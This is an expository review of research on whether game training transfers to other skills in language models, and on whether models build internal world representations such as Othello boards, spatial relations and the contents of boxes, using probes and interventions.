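*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence about how training on games affects other skills. The researchers took a model that accepts both pictures and text and trained it on the arcade game Snake and on a puzzle about how far an object has turned. The model's average score on three sets of mathematics problems with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. The gains were much larger in geometry, from 44.8% to 57.1%, and in arithmetic about scenes of simple objects, from 54.9% to 81.7%.

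Training on Snake with random moves marked as correct left the overall average almost unchanged, at 49.4% compared with 49.1% for the original model, so the content of the game mattered. But the instructions for Snake also included mathematical hints, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. When Xie and colleagues removed the hints, the model trained on Snake scored 48.0% on the mathematics problems, only 0.3 points above the original. Most of the gain in geometry and almost all of the gain on the scenes of objects remained, with scores of 50.1% and 80.4%. These gains should be easier to explain, because the game itself requires spatial reasoning.

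The kind of improvement also depended on the game. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with coordinates, while the turning puzzle helped more with angles and lengths. Common-elements theory predicts this pattern for people. However, several models that other researchers had trained on mathematics or general visual reasoning also scored about 80% on the scenes of objects, so that gain doesn't require games.

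In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train copies of a small language model on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The mathematics and programming copies served as something like an active control group. On 3,100 reasoning problems, the original model scored 56.0%, the programming copy 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the games copy 63.5%. Training on games raised the original model's score by 7.4 points, only 1.2 points more than training on mathematics did. Some of the test problems were games, and results on separate tests of mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

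Models that score well on games also tend to score well on other tasks, much as chess players tend to do well on cognitive tests. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) reports a strong correlation between scores on toy games and on realistic visual problems across 25 models. But when the researchers showed the models a worked example from a game before a realistic problem, several models got better at reasoning about constraints, while their perception of fine detail consistently got worse. The correlation makes games useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that practice at games improves performance on other tasks.

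### Did the games teach reasoning or draw it out?

Training on a game might teach a model a new way of reasoning, or it might only make the model more likely to use one it had already learned from ordinary text. Several results from the SPIRAL experiment favour the second explanation. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games, even though Kuhn poker uses only three cards and offers little to learn. The same model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge rose from 47.2% to 58.5%, although the games don't cover subjects such as biology or law. The lower figure comes from a test with worked examples, so the comparison isn't exact. Models that already had further training gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points.

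In the games themselves, the base model won an average of 18.7% of its games against a fixed opponent, and self-play training with SPIRAL raised this to 59.5%. The standard version of the same model, trained to follow instructions but not through SPIRAL, won 57.6%. Quite different training can therefore produce much of the same improvement.

Liu and colleagues argue that particular methods carried over from games to mathematics. They used another model to label the trained model's written reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis was found in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, while calculations of expected value were found in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This fits the idea that the trained model reuses a method where it suits the problem. It doesn't show where the method came from, since case-by-case analysis is also common in textbooks.

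*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides better evidence that training on puzzles can give a model new abilities. A language model with 7 billion weights studied worked examples of constraint puzzles and then practised on them by reinforcement learning. The share of a set of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%, although the added training contained no mathematics. If practice only made the model's usual answers more consistent, this share should hardly have changed. But the model may already have been able to produce the correct solutions, only too rarely for them to turn up in 32 attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an active debate over whether skills transfer to very different tasks and whether reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

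### When there is little to draw out

If reinforcement learning mostly builds on what a model already knows, it should struggle where the model knows little. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this result in chess. The researchers trained three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights on chess puzzles, listing the legal moves in every prompt. They tried rewarding only the correct move, and also scoring each move by a strong chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. The scores usually worked better, but the models stopped improving at about 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, well short of the 60% to 80% the researchers give for human experts.

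Training two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their explanations more thorough but didn't raise this limit. So Hwang and colleagues tested the original models on basic chess skills. Given a position and one to five moves, none of them ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. When they had to choose the better of two moves, even the versions trained to follow instructions were right only 52% to 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the models had learned too little chess from their original training text for reinforcement learning to build on.

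In the test of positions, one wrong character made an answer wrong, so a model could know a good deal about the board and still fail. The researchers also didn't vary how much chess the models had learned beforehand, so they couldn't show that this caused the limit.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion weights on different amounts of human chess, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. The better a network predicted human moves before the puzzle training, the better it did afterwards, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Networks that had trained on more games also improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern in a language model trained on different amounts of mathematical text.

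They could also check whether the puzzle training taught new moves, because they knew the probability the network gave every legal move before and after it. On easy puzzles, the training mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the network's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Teaching new moves and drawing out existing ones therefore seem to be two ends of a scale, and the balance between them depends on how hard the problem is.

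### Why a language model differs from a child learning chess

Models trained on games generalise most like human experts on tasks close to their training. The network of Mészáros and colleagues kept most of its skill in Chess960 but lost some, as a chess specialist does outside her own openings. The similarity seems to fail for distant tasks, since some language models improve on such tasks after playing noughts and crosses, while chess lessons have no clear effect on children's mathematics.

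But a base language model has already absorbed a great deal of mathematics that it often fails to use, so almost any good training could help. Chess can't help a nine-year-old in this way, because she hasn't already learned methods from thousands of mathematics textbooks. The small gains in models that had already received good training look more like the results from schools.

Playing games and solving mathematics problems also have more in common for a model than for a child. In SPIRAL, the model writes several sentences of reasoning before every move, as it does when solving mathematics problems. When Liu and colleagues removed the correction b from training, the model gradually stopped writing its reasoning, and its average on the academic tests fell from 44% to 40%. Written reasoning may be the element the two tasks share, which would make the gains compatible with common-elements theory.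 Children in chess lessons mostly move pieces, although one study found a benefit when instructors taught explicit methods for solving chess problems.

A closer comparison with a child would need a language model trained on text with very little mathematics. If training on games still improved the model's mathematics, the improvement could hardly come from methods in that text.

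## Do the findings hold when a model learns several games or starts from general text?

Othello-GPT learned one game, with one set of rules and one token for each square, starting from random weights. A general-purpose language model learns many subjects at once, from text that states the same facts in many different ways. Training it on a game therefore starts from weights that already reflect a great deal of text. Researchers have changed these features of the Othello experiment one at a time. If the model still forms an internal record of the board after a change, that record doesn't depend on the feature they changed.

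### Two sets of rules in one network

*MetaOthello* trained networks of the same design as Othello-GPT on mixtures of two games. One game was usually ordinary Othello, which the researchers call Classic. They paired it with three variants:

- NoMidFlip has the same starting position and the same test for a legal move, but a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. If a move traps four discs in a row, Classic flips all four and NoMidFlip flips the first and last. If it traps one or two, the games agree.
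- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out. Players may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs leave the board instead of flipping. Squares can become empty again, so a game can last much longer than 60 moves.
- Iago has exactly the rules of Classic but scrambles the tokens, so the token for c4 in Classic might mean h7 in Iago.

Each mixed network trained on 20 million random games of each kind. The games differ in how many moves are legal at a time, so the researchers used a score that allows for this:

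score = 1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U)

Here P is the correct set of probabilities for the next move, Q is the network's, U gives every move the same probability, and D measures how far the second set is from the first. A perfect network scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Every mixed network scored at least 0.98 on both of its games, within 0.005 of a network trained on only one game.

### One board or two?

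Linear probes could read the board in every game. To test whether the model uses the same internal record of the board across games, the researchers compared the directions the probes used for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also measured the similarity after rotating one game's whole set of directions to fit the other's as closely as possible. A rotation preserves the angles within a set, so a close fit means the two sets have the same internal layout.

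| Directions compared | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in most layers | up to 0.05 higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

The last row is needed because a rotation in 512 dimensions has so much freedom that it can make even random directions look fairly similar.

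When the games' rules differ but their tokens don't, the network largely uses one record of the board for all of them. The researchers confirmed this by editing the board while the network processed one of the variants, using directions from a probe trained on Classic. The predictions changed to fit the edited board almost as accurately as when they used the variant's own probe. Because the edit added the direction at all eight layers, it was strong enough to work when the two games' directions overlapped substantially but weren't identical. It worked on DelFlank, for example, whose directions match those of Classic only moderately.

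Iago's directions for a given square, by contrast, are almost perpendicular to Classic's, but the two sets have nearly the same layout. The researchers fitted a single rotation to the network's activations, pooled across layers. They gave the network a Classic record, applied the rotation at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. With the rotation at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, far worse than guessing.

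*MetaOthello* concludes that the network builds one representation of the board that doesn't depend on the labels. That describes the rule variants well, but for Iago it would be more accurate to say that the network has the same layout in two orientations. A probe for one orientation works on the other only after the rotation between them is applied.

### How the network settles which rules apply

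Many records are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Suppose such a record is equally likely to come from either game, and that Classic allows 8 next moves, NoMidFlip allows 10, and 7 are legal in both. The best prediction gives each of the 7 shared moves a probability of ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1/10, or 11.25%. The one move that only Classic allows gets 6.25%, and the three that only NoMidFlip allows get 5% each. To predict the next move well, the network needs information from both boards and an estimate of how likely each game is.

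The network's directions for a square differ between Classic and NoMidFlip mainly when the square's contents often differ between the two games. By the last layer, the probability that the contents differ accounts for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differ. The directions for "empty" are nearly identical, because neither game ever empties a square.

A linear probe can also estimate which game is in progress. In the first four layers it does no better than a probe on the move list, but from the fifth layer on it is about 90% accurate. The researchers traced this estimate to a small circuit. Neurons in the fourth layer respond strongly on squares where the two boards differ and hardly at all elsewhere. One attention head in the fifth layer passes the result on, and neurons in that layer process it further. Switching off this head reduced the network's internal evidence for the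 correct game about ten times as much as switching off the next most important head in the layer.

To test the circuit, the researchers steered it on new records that were consistent with both games, and measured the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of them. Without steering, 48% of that probability went to Classic moves. Steering towards Classic raised this share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1%. Steering the next most important head in the same way did not change the share.

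The circuit matters in only a few positions. Disabling it lowered the probability on legal moves slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this effect, because the same moves are usually legal in both games.

### When one game becomes improbable

Classic and DelFlank separate much faster. If Classic allows 8 moves at every turn and DelFlank allows 32, any particular legal record is four times as probable under Classic after one move, and about a million times as probable after ten. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to still fit both games at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12.

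Some longer records fit both games, but training almost never rewards the network for treating one as DelFlank. On these records, the Classic probe at the fifth layer was right about 99% of the time. The DelFlank probe works well on ordinary DelFlank games, but here it was right only about 67% of the time because the network's representation of the improbable board had degraded.

Steering at the fifth layer had no effect here. Steering at the second layer made the network favour DelFlank moves and raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe at the fifth layer from 67.1% to 77.4%. Apparently the network selects Classic in its early layers, before it has computed much of the alternative board, so a later intervention has too little of that board to act on. With NoMidFlip, by contrast, both boards are still available in the middle of the network, though the probe for the NoMidFlip board becomes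 less accurate as the game goes on.

A perfect predictor would also favor Classic, so the degradation of the DelFlank board isn't an error. But whether a probe finds a second world model can therefore depend on how probable the text makes that second game. A researcher who tested only records in which DelFlank was unlikely might wrongly conclude that the network had never learned it.

The researchers point out that they tested only one small architecture on pairs of games in equal proportions and used mainly linear probes, while real text contains many implicit rule systems. They also trained each network only once, so the circuit might form elsewhere in another run.

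### The same game in different vocabularies

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) kept the rules of Othello fixed and varied how the moves were written. They built three kinds of artificial language: atomic languages use one token for each move, split languages use one to three tokens per move, and compositional languages write the column and row separately. They trained a network on games in two languages, fitted a nonlinear probe to its activations for one language, and used the same probe to read the board from its activations for the other.

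They also introduced *anchor tokens*, which stand for the same move in both languages, much as "taxi" is spelled the same in English and French. The table shows the share of squares the probe classified correctly in the language it wasn't trained on.

| Languages | No anchor tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 53% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Atomic and split | 47% | 47% | 73% | 97% |
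| Atomic and compositional | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |

Without anchors, a probe trained on one language reads the board well in that language but fails in the other. This agrees with the result for Iago, where the directions for the two games were unrelated until the researchers rotated them. Hua and colleagues didn't try a rotation, so their networks may also have had matching layouts in different orientations. Four shared moves out of about 60 were enough to align the network's records of the board in the two languages. When two languages had no tokens in common but each shared four with a third, the probe still reached 97%.

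In a network trained on 20 languages without anchors, the languages formed clusters. A probe worked well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. The researchers couldn't control which languages clustered together.

Even when the languages shared a record, what the network learned in one didn't carry over to the other. The researchers first trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, which left room for improvement, and then fine-tuned the networks on more varied games in one language. Performance improved in that language and declined in the other. It improved in both only when the original training had the network read either language but always write its predictions in a single common vocabulary. The network had probably learned a common board but a separate way of turning it into tokens for each language, with fine-tuning mostly changing only one of those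 ways.

### Shared words in real languages

*False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairly close test of the anchor finding in text. The researchers trained small language models on English and one other language, controlling which tokens the two languages shared without changing how the text was divided into tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on English examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on the same task in the other language. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The models scored between 33% and 43%, depending on the language, when the two languages shared no tokens, and between 48% and 75% with the normal overlap.

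Shared tokens also made the activations for words with similar meanings more alike, as *mOthello* would predict. Some similarity remained without any shared tokens, perhaps because people use real languages in similar ways to describe similar things. But the skill also transferred in these models, whereas anchors alone didn't produce transfer in Othello. The task may explain the difference, because its three possible answers were the same in every language. This gave the models something like the common output vocabulary that made transfer work in Othello.

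von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, found a separation closer to the one in *mOthello*. They trained 39 models with a billion weights each on one or two of five languages, and varied how much of the token vocabulary each language received. For each sentence, they checked whether its true translation had the most similar activations. A fairer share of the vocabulary made this much more common in the early and middle layers. But it made almost no difference to how much a second language helped or hurt the prediction of the first. Averaged over language pairs, each of the four kinds of vocabulary gave a result within half a percentage point of the average for all four.

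This was transfer during the original training rather than after fine-tuning on one language, so it doesn't exactly repeat the Othello experiment. But it supports the more general point that two languages can share representations even when learning one doesn't improve the model's performance in the other.

Sharing can also break down when a model learns something new. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities without giving them the coordinates. Networks trained on several kinds of question developed more similar maps, even when they had no kind of question in common. Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on angle questions, the network could also use the new cities in other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distance questions,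 it could use them only for distances. Mixing distance questions with another kind often spoiled the other kind's benefit, and linear probes then misplaced the new cities by nearly ten times as much, even though the network already had a clean map of the old ones.

### Starting from a model trained on text

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models with varying architectures on records of Othello games, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on text. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was an illegal move after training on random games.

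| Model | 200,000 games, random start | 200,000 games, text start | 2 million games, random start | 2 million games, text start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 19.9% | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| Bart | 14.2% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| T5 | 15.7% | 32.6% | 10.1% | 13.9% |
| Flan-T5 | 21.2% | 45.0% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama-2 | 16.9% | 33.4% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| Mistral | 17.7% | 18.2% | 8.3% | 7.7% |
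| Qwen2.5 | 20.1% | 23.4% | 9.2% | 10.8% |

After training on the full set of more than 20 million games, fewer than 0.1% of each version's predictions were illegal. With fewer games, earlier training on text usually made Othello harder to learn. Mistral was a partial exception. After 2,000 games, 33.8% of its predictions were illegal, compared with 48.2% from a random start. The overall pattern is evidence against skill transfer from text to Othello, at least when the moves are written as 60 arbitrary words. It doesn't show whether text-trained models represent the situations described in their training text.

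Yuan and Søgaard's main claim rests on what they call *unsupervised grounding*. They measured how closely two models' activations match, whereas grounding usually means connecting symbols to the things they stand for, which here would be squares on a board. They looked for a matrix W that brings WF₁ as close as possible to F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are the two models' last-layer activations. In the supervised version, they specified which activations came from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they trained a second network to tell the two models' activations apart while adjusting W to make this harder. They then refined W and calculated the cosine similarity on new games.

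The paper reports up to 99% for unsupervised grounding, but the highest unsupervised similarity it lists is 97.2%, between Bart and Mistral, and the lowest is 72.6%. None of these figures measures how well a model's activations match the real board. Two models would also match to some extent if both recorded only how many moves had been played and which squares were occupied. The comparison lacks an untrained network, which would show how much similarity the method finds without any learning. In *MetaOthello*, fitting a rotation alone raised the similarity of random directions to 0.68.

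The matching models' low accuracy is another reason for doubt. All the listed similarities come from models that started with random weights and trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, Bart's top move was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%, so their close match can't mean that both represent the board accurately. Yuan and Søgaard also show example positions in which the square most similar to a model's predicted move is next to it on the board. This is more direct evidence of a spatial layout, but it comes from very few positions.

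The experiment shows that several architectures can learn to make legal moves from move lists, whether or not they have learned from text first. Together with the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT, this makes it likely that many of them would also learn to keep a record of the board. The experiment can't show that general text produces such a record, because every model had trained on Othello before the researchers examined it, and the similarity scores left out the text-trained versions. To test that, researchers would have to look for a record of some situation in a language model trained only on ordinary text.

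### From two games to thousands

A general-purpose model has to deal with far more rule systems than these networks did, and usually nobody has written the rules down for it. Suppose a report says that the mayor of Port Ansel has resigned but doesn't name the country. Whether her deputy takes over automatically depends on that country's law, so a model should spread its predictions over several legal systems and rule some out as more details appear. If it works like the *MetaOthello* networks, it will keep track of the plausible rules and represent the improbable ones poorly. It would be least reliable when an improbable rule applies, such as an odd provision in the town's charter.

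General-purpose models can assign probability to several possible answers at once. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed examples of several simple tasks. All three models gave a noticeable probability to the answers for at least two tasks. But the probabilities were uneven, and the answers for some tasks got almost none, although each task had 20 examples. This result concerns the probabilities of answers, so it doesn't show whether a model has several internal records at once.

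A model can represent many systems in relatively few dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes, without showing them the separate outputs. A joint record of every combination of states would need 242 dimensions, while separate records for each process would need only 10 in total. The networks used about 10, even when they had room for all 242. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other, the networks still began with separate records, which made their predictions worse, and added dimensions only later. For N processes with three states each, separate records need 2N dimensions and a joint record needs 3ᴺ − 1, so the difference grows very quickly with N. But separate records keep all the information needed for prediction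 only if the processes are independent once the tokens are known, and the laws, money and loyalties in a news story constantly affect each other.

The *MetaOthello* games are also unusually easy to combine because they all use the same board. A contract and a football match have no such common state, so the sharing between Classic and NoMidFlip is probably close to the best case. The circuit that separates those two games detects squares where their boards differ, but a large model could hardly learn a separate comparison for every pair of rule systems, since a thousand systems make 499,500 pairs. It would need a more general way to work out which rules apply, and training on two games at a time doesn't require one.

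## Do general-purpose language models represent the situations they read about?

Researchers have looked for two kinds of information in models trained mainly on text. The first is fixed facts, such as where Paris is, which a model can learn once and store in its weights. The second is facts specific to a single text, such as who is running the council in Port Ansel, which a model has to work out as it reads. The state of an Othello board is the second kind, because it differs from game to game.

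### Places, dates and directions

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that models encode both linearly. When they ran place names through a model, linear probes could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. Similar probes could estimate dates.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object that such a code may only reflect which words occur near each other. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) cites older studies that found geographic information in these patterns, including one that recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. The code could still be useful to the model, but it is weaker evidence of a world model than the representation of the Othello board, which the network has to compute from the moves.

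Tehenan and colleagues studied positions that a text describes, which is closer to the Othello case. They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. But the word "above" is in the sentence, so a program that searched for it would do just as well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would therefore not count the model's representation of the relation as learned.

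The arrangement of the codes is more informative. If the model had a single vertical axis, the direction for "below" would be the reverse of the direction for "above". In layer 24, "left" came within 15 degrees of the reverse of "right", but "above" was 63 degrees from the reverse of "below", and "in front" was 84 degrees from the reverse of "behind". An angle of 90 degrees would mean no relation. When the researchers projected the directions onto three dimensions chosen to fit the data, all three pairs came within 13 degrees of being exact opposites. This is weaker evidence than the small angles suggest, because a well-chosen projection tends to make directions look tidier, much as a fitted rotation made random directions look similar in *MetaOthello*.

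The researchers also added one of the directions to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. In 100 trials for each relation, the answer matched the added direction every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and 5 times for "behind".

So most of these directions affect the output. But a trial counted as a success if the answer contained the right word, so the edit may only have made that word more likely. When researchers edit Othello-GPT's representation of square d4, its predictions for other squares change as the rules require. A comparable test here would be to edit the model's representation so that the cup is above the table, and then ask the model where the table is.

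### Boxes whose contents change

None of these descriptions changes as the text goes on. For changing situations, many researchers use a task about boxes that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. Here is a shortened example:

> The key is in Box 0, the coin is in Box 1, the map and the pen are in Box 2. Put the lamp into Box 1. Remove the pen from Box 2. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

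The model should continue with the coin, the lamp and the key, in any order. A reader who kept a running state would update this record after every sentence:

| After reading | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening description | key | coin | map, pen |
| Put the lamp into Box 1 | key | coin, lamp | map, pen |
| Remove the pen from Box 2 | key | coin, lamp | map |
| Move the key to Box 1 | – | coin, lamp, key | map |

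The state is small and exact, as in Othello, but the text is English and the model has no special training on boxes.

Early results were discouraging. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, recount that models trained purely on text failed at entity tracking even with 175 billion weights, and that the first model to succeed had extra training on program code. An earlier study had seemed to decode the states of entities from a model's activations, but most of its accuracy came from trivial cases.

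### Reading one box or all of them

A model that succeeds at the task might keep the whole table up to date, or it might do nothing until it reaches the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tried to find out which. They used seven boxes, 100 possible objects and up to 12 operations. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion weights and extra training on code, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-70B. At the final "the", just before the model names an object, they trained three sets of linear probes:

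- Whole-situation probes choose which of the seven boxes an object is in, or "not present".
- Single-box probes decide whether an object is in the box that the question is about.
- Mention probes decide whether the text has mentioned an object at all.

Most of the 100 objects are missing from any one text, so a probe could score well by always answering "not present". The researchers therefore counted only the objects that the text mentioned. In CodeLlama, the whole-situation probes stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The single-box probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and the mention probes also did well. Just before the model answers, its activations therefore contain much information about Box 1 and about which objects have been mentioned, but the probes could not recover the whole table from them.

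The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probes did on a single box, because most of the objects in a text are not in that box, so "no" is usually the right answer. The probes found only 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually there.

The missing table might have been elsewhere. For instance, the model could record each box's contents while reading a sentence about it, then retrieve the record later. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the box numbers in those sentences and found little sign of this. For CodeLlama, the probes found 29% of the objects in a box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were in the box were actually there. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. They tested only the last layer in this experiment, so an earlier layer could hold a better record.

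Once it reaches the question, the model seems to collect all the relevant sentences at once rather than work through the changes to Box 1 in order, one layer after another. If it worked in order, a probe for the box's original contents should work best in an early layer, and a probe for its final contents in a later one. But the original and final contents became readable in roughly the same layers.

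Failed probes are weak evidence that a model lacks a representation. Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues changed the probes' labels, and the box probes may also use the wrong labels. CodeLlama may also lack a full record of the boxes' contents because it can't work them out. With no worked examples in its prompt, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box less than 30% of the time.

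Llama-3.1-70B is a better test. Given two worked examples, it answered correctly 91% of the time after one change to the box and 57% of the time after seven. Probes for the whole situation also scored poorly on this model, although the researchers ran them without the examples. Better evidence comes from how these models find objects and the mistakes they make as a result.

### Finding an object by its place in the text

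To answer a question about Box 1, a model has to connect each object with its box, which is called *binding*. Earlier studies summarised by Tang and colleagues found that models do this partly by position. When the question mentions Box 1, attention heads look back to the earlier mention of Box 1 and retrieve the box's place in the order, such as "second". Heads in later layers use that place to find the object and copy its name into the answer. This mechanism is called a *look-back*.

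Those studies used boxes whose contents never changed. Tang and colleagues ran two texts through the model to test whether it handles "put" sentences the same way. In text A, the object in Box 1 came second in the opening list. Text B had different objects, and the one in Box 1 came first. They then copied the middle-layer activations at the last token from A to B. The model named the second object in B's list, although that object was in another box. The copied activations must have carried the object's position in the list, because its name would have led the model to answer with an object from A.

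The same thing happened with objects that "put" sentences had added. The model used partly different attention heads for the opening list and for "put" sentences, but both sets passed on positions in the same code. This method doesn't require the model to keep a record of the contents. It is more like looking back through a page to answer a question than remembering what was on it.

### An object removed from every box

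The model can add objects to an answer by looking back, but after "Remove the pen from Box 2" it has to leave the pen out. Tang and colleagues found that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object, which makes the object less likely to appear in later answers. They located the tag by intervening on the model's activations. Erasing the tag at the word "pen" brought the pen back into the answers, while erasing the corresponding signal at the box number had no effect.

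The tag that matters therefore marks the pen as gone without recording which box it left. The original task never exposes this flaw, because it has only one of each object, so a removed pen is gone from every box. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on three kinds of text, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the coin or its equivalent.

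| Text | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B errors | Llama-3.1-70B errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in Box 1. Remove the coin from Box 0. | Box 1 still has a coin | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 1 each have a coin. Remove the coin from Box 0. | Box 1 still has a coin | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the coin from Box 1. Put the coin in Box 0. | Box 0 has a coin | 62% | 1% |

When the researchers erased the tag in the failed cases, the missing object returned in 59% to 74% of them for the first two rows. Erasing it worked less well when someone had put the coin back, probably because the model also has to track which sentence came last.

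The error in the first row is the least troubling, since a person might also suspect that the writer meant Box 1. The second is clearly a mistake. Llama-3.1-70B almost never makes the third, so it must take some account of the order of events and can't rely only on a single permanent tag. But a model that used a correct table of each box's contents would make none of these mistakes. The mistakes therefore support the same conclusion as the probes, and this evidence holds whether or not such a table would be encoded linearly.

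### Stories and conversations

Sentences about numbered boxes read more like a computer program than a story. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short narratives in which people carry objects from place to place, then asked both language models and 48 human participants where one of the objects had ended up. When the human participants had to recall the place, their accuracy fell from 87% for one object that stayed put to 65% for three objects moving among three places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got nearly everything right.

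Much smaller models also did well. In the Pythia family, accuracy at choosing between a right and a wrong ending rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion. A model with 410 million weights was already about as accurate as people. The results held when the stories used invented words for the objects, so the models weren't just guessing where such objects usually belong.

The models had an advantage, however, because they could look back at the whole story while answering, whereas people had up to 40 seconds to read it and then answered from memory. When asked where the key is, for example, a model could often find the answer in the last sentence about the key, without having followed the other objects.

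*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. The researchers made small changes to conversations, such as replacing "he didn't" with "he did", and asked models yes-or-no questions about them. GPT-3.5 answered correctly on every version of a conversation only 43% of the time. But it was right about 71% of the time on both the original and the altered conversations, so the changes had little effect on its average accuracy. The 43% figure is low mostly because a model that is often wrong will seldom be right several times in a row. The models tested were also small or old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

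### How many updates can a transformer follow?

Looking back for the latest mention of an object stops working when each change depends on the one before. Suppose Ana has an apple, Ben has a banana and Cal has nothing. Ana and Ben swap what they're holding, then Ben and Cal do, then Ana and Cal. The descriptions of the swaps don't mention the apple, so a reader has to follow it from Ana to Ben to Cal and back to Ana.

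A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs each one once before producing the next token, so a longer text gives it more to process but no more steps to process it in. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, summarise theoretical work showing that a transformer therefore can't solve a problem for texts of every length if the only way to solve it is to apply the updates one after another. For long series of swaps among five or more objects, this conclusion rests on an unproven but widely believed conjecture about computation.

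The limit is less severe than it sounds, because swaps can be combined in parallel. Call the three people's positions 1, 2 and 3. Swapping 1 with 2 and then 2 with 3 has the same effect as one rearrangement, in which the item at 1 goes to 3, the item at 2 goes to 1 and the item at 3 goes to 2. Anyone can work this out without knowing who holds what. A network can therefore combine all the neighbouring pairs of swaps at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For N swaps this takes about

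log₂ N

rounds, so 8 swaps need 3 rounds and 1,024 need only 10. Li, Guo and Andreas described parallel algorithms of this kind in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), after examining transformers trained specifically to combine rearrangements. Those networks built up the answer over successive layers, which Tang and colleagues did not see in the box task. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less reason to do so because the box sentences name the objects.

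Rezaee and colleagues tested general-purpose models on similar problems. In one, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the model has to say whether one of them is now to the left or right of another. The table shows accuracy on 50 test sequences after different numbers of swaps. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | 0 swaps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
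| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% | 48% | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, written reasoning | 97% | 85% | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 82% | 54% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B, written reasoning | 96% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

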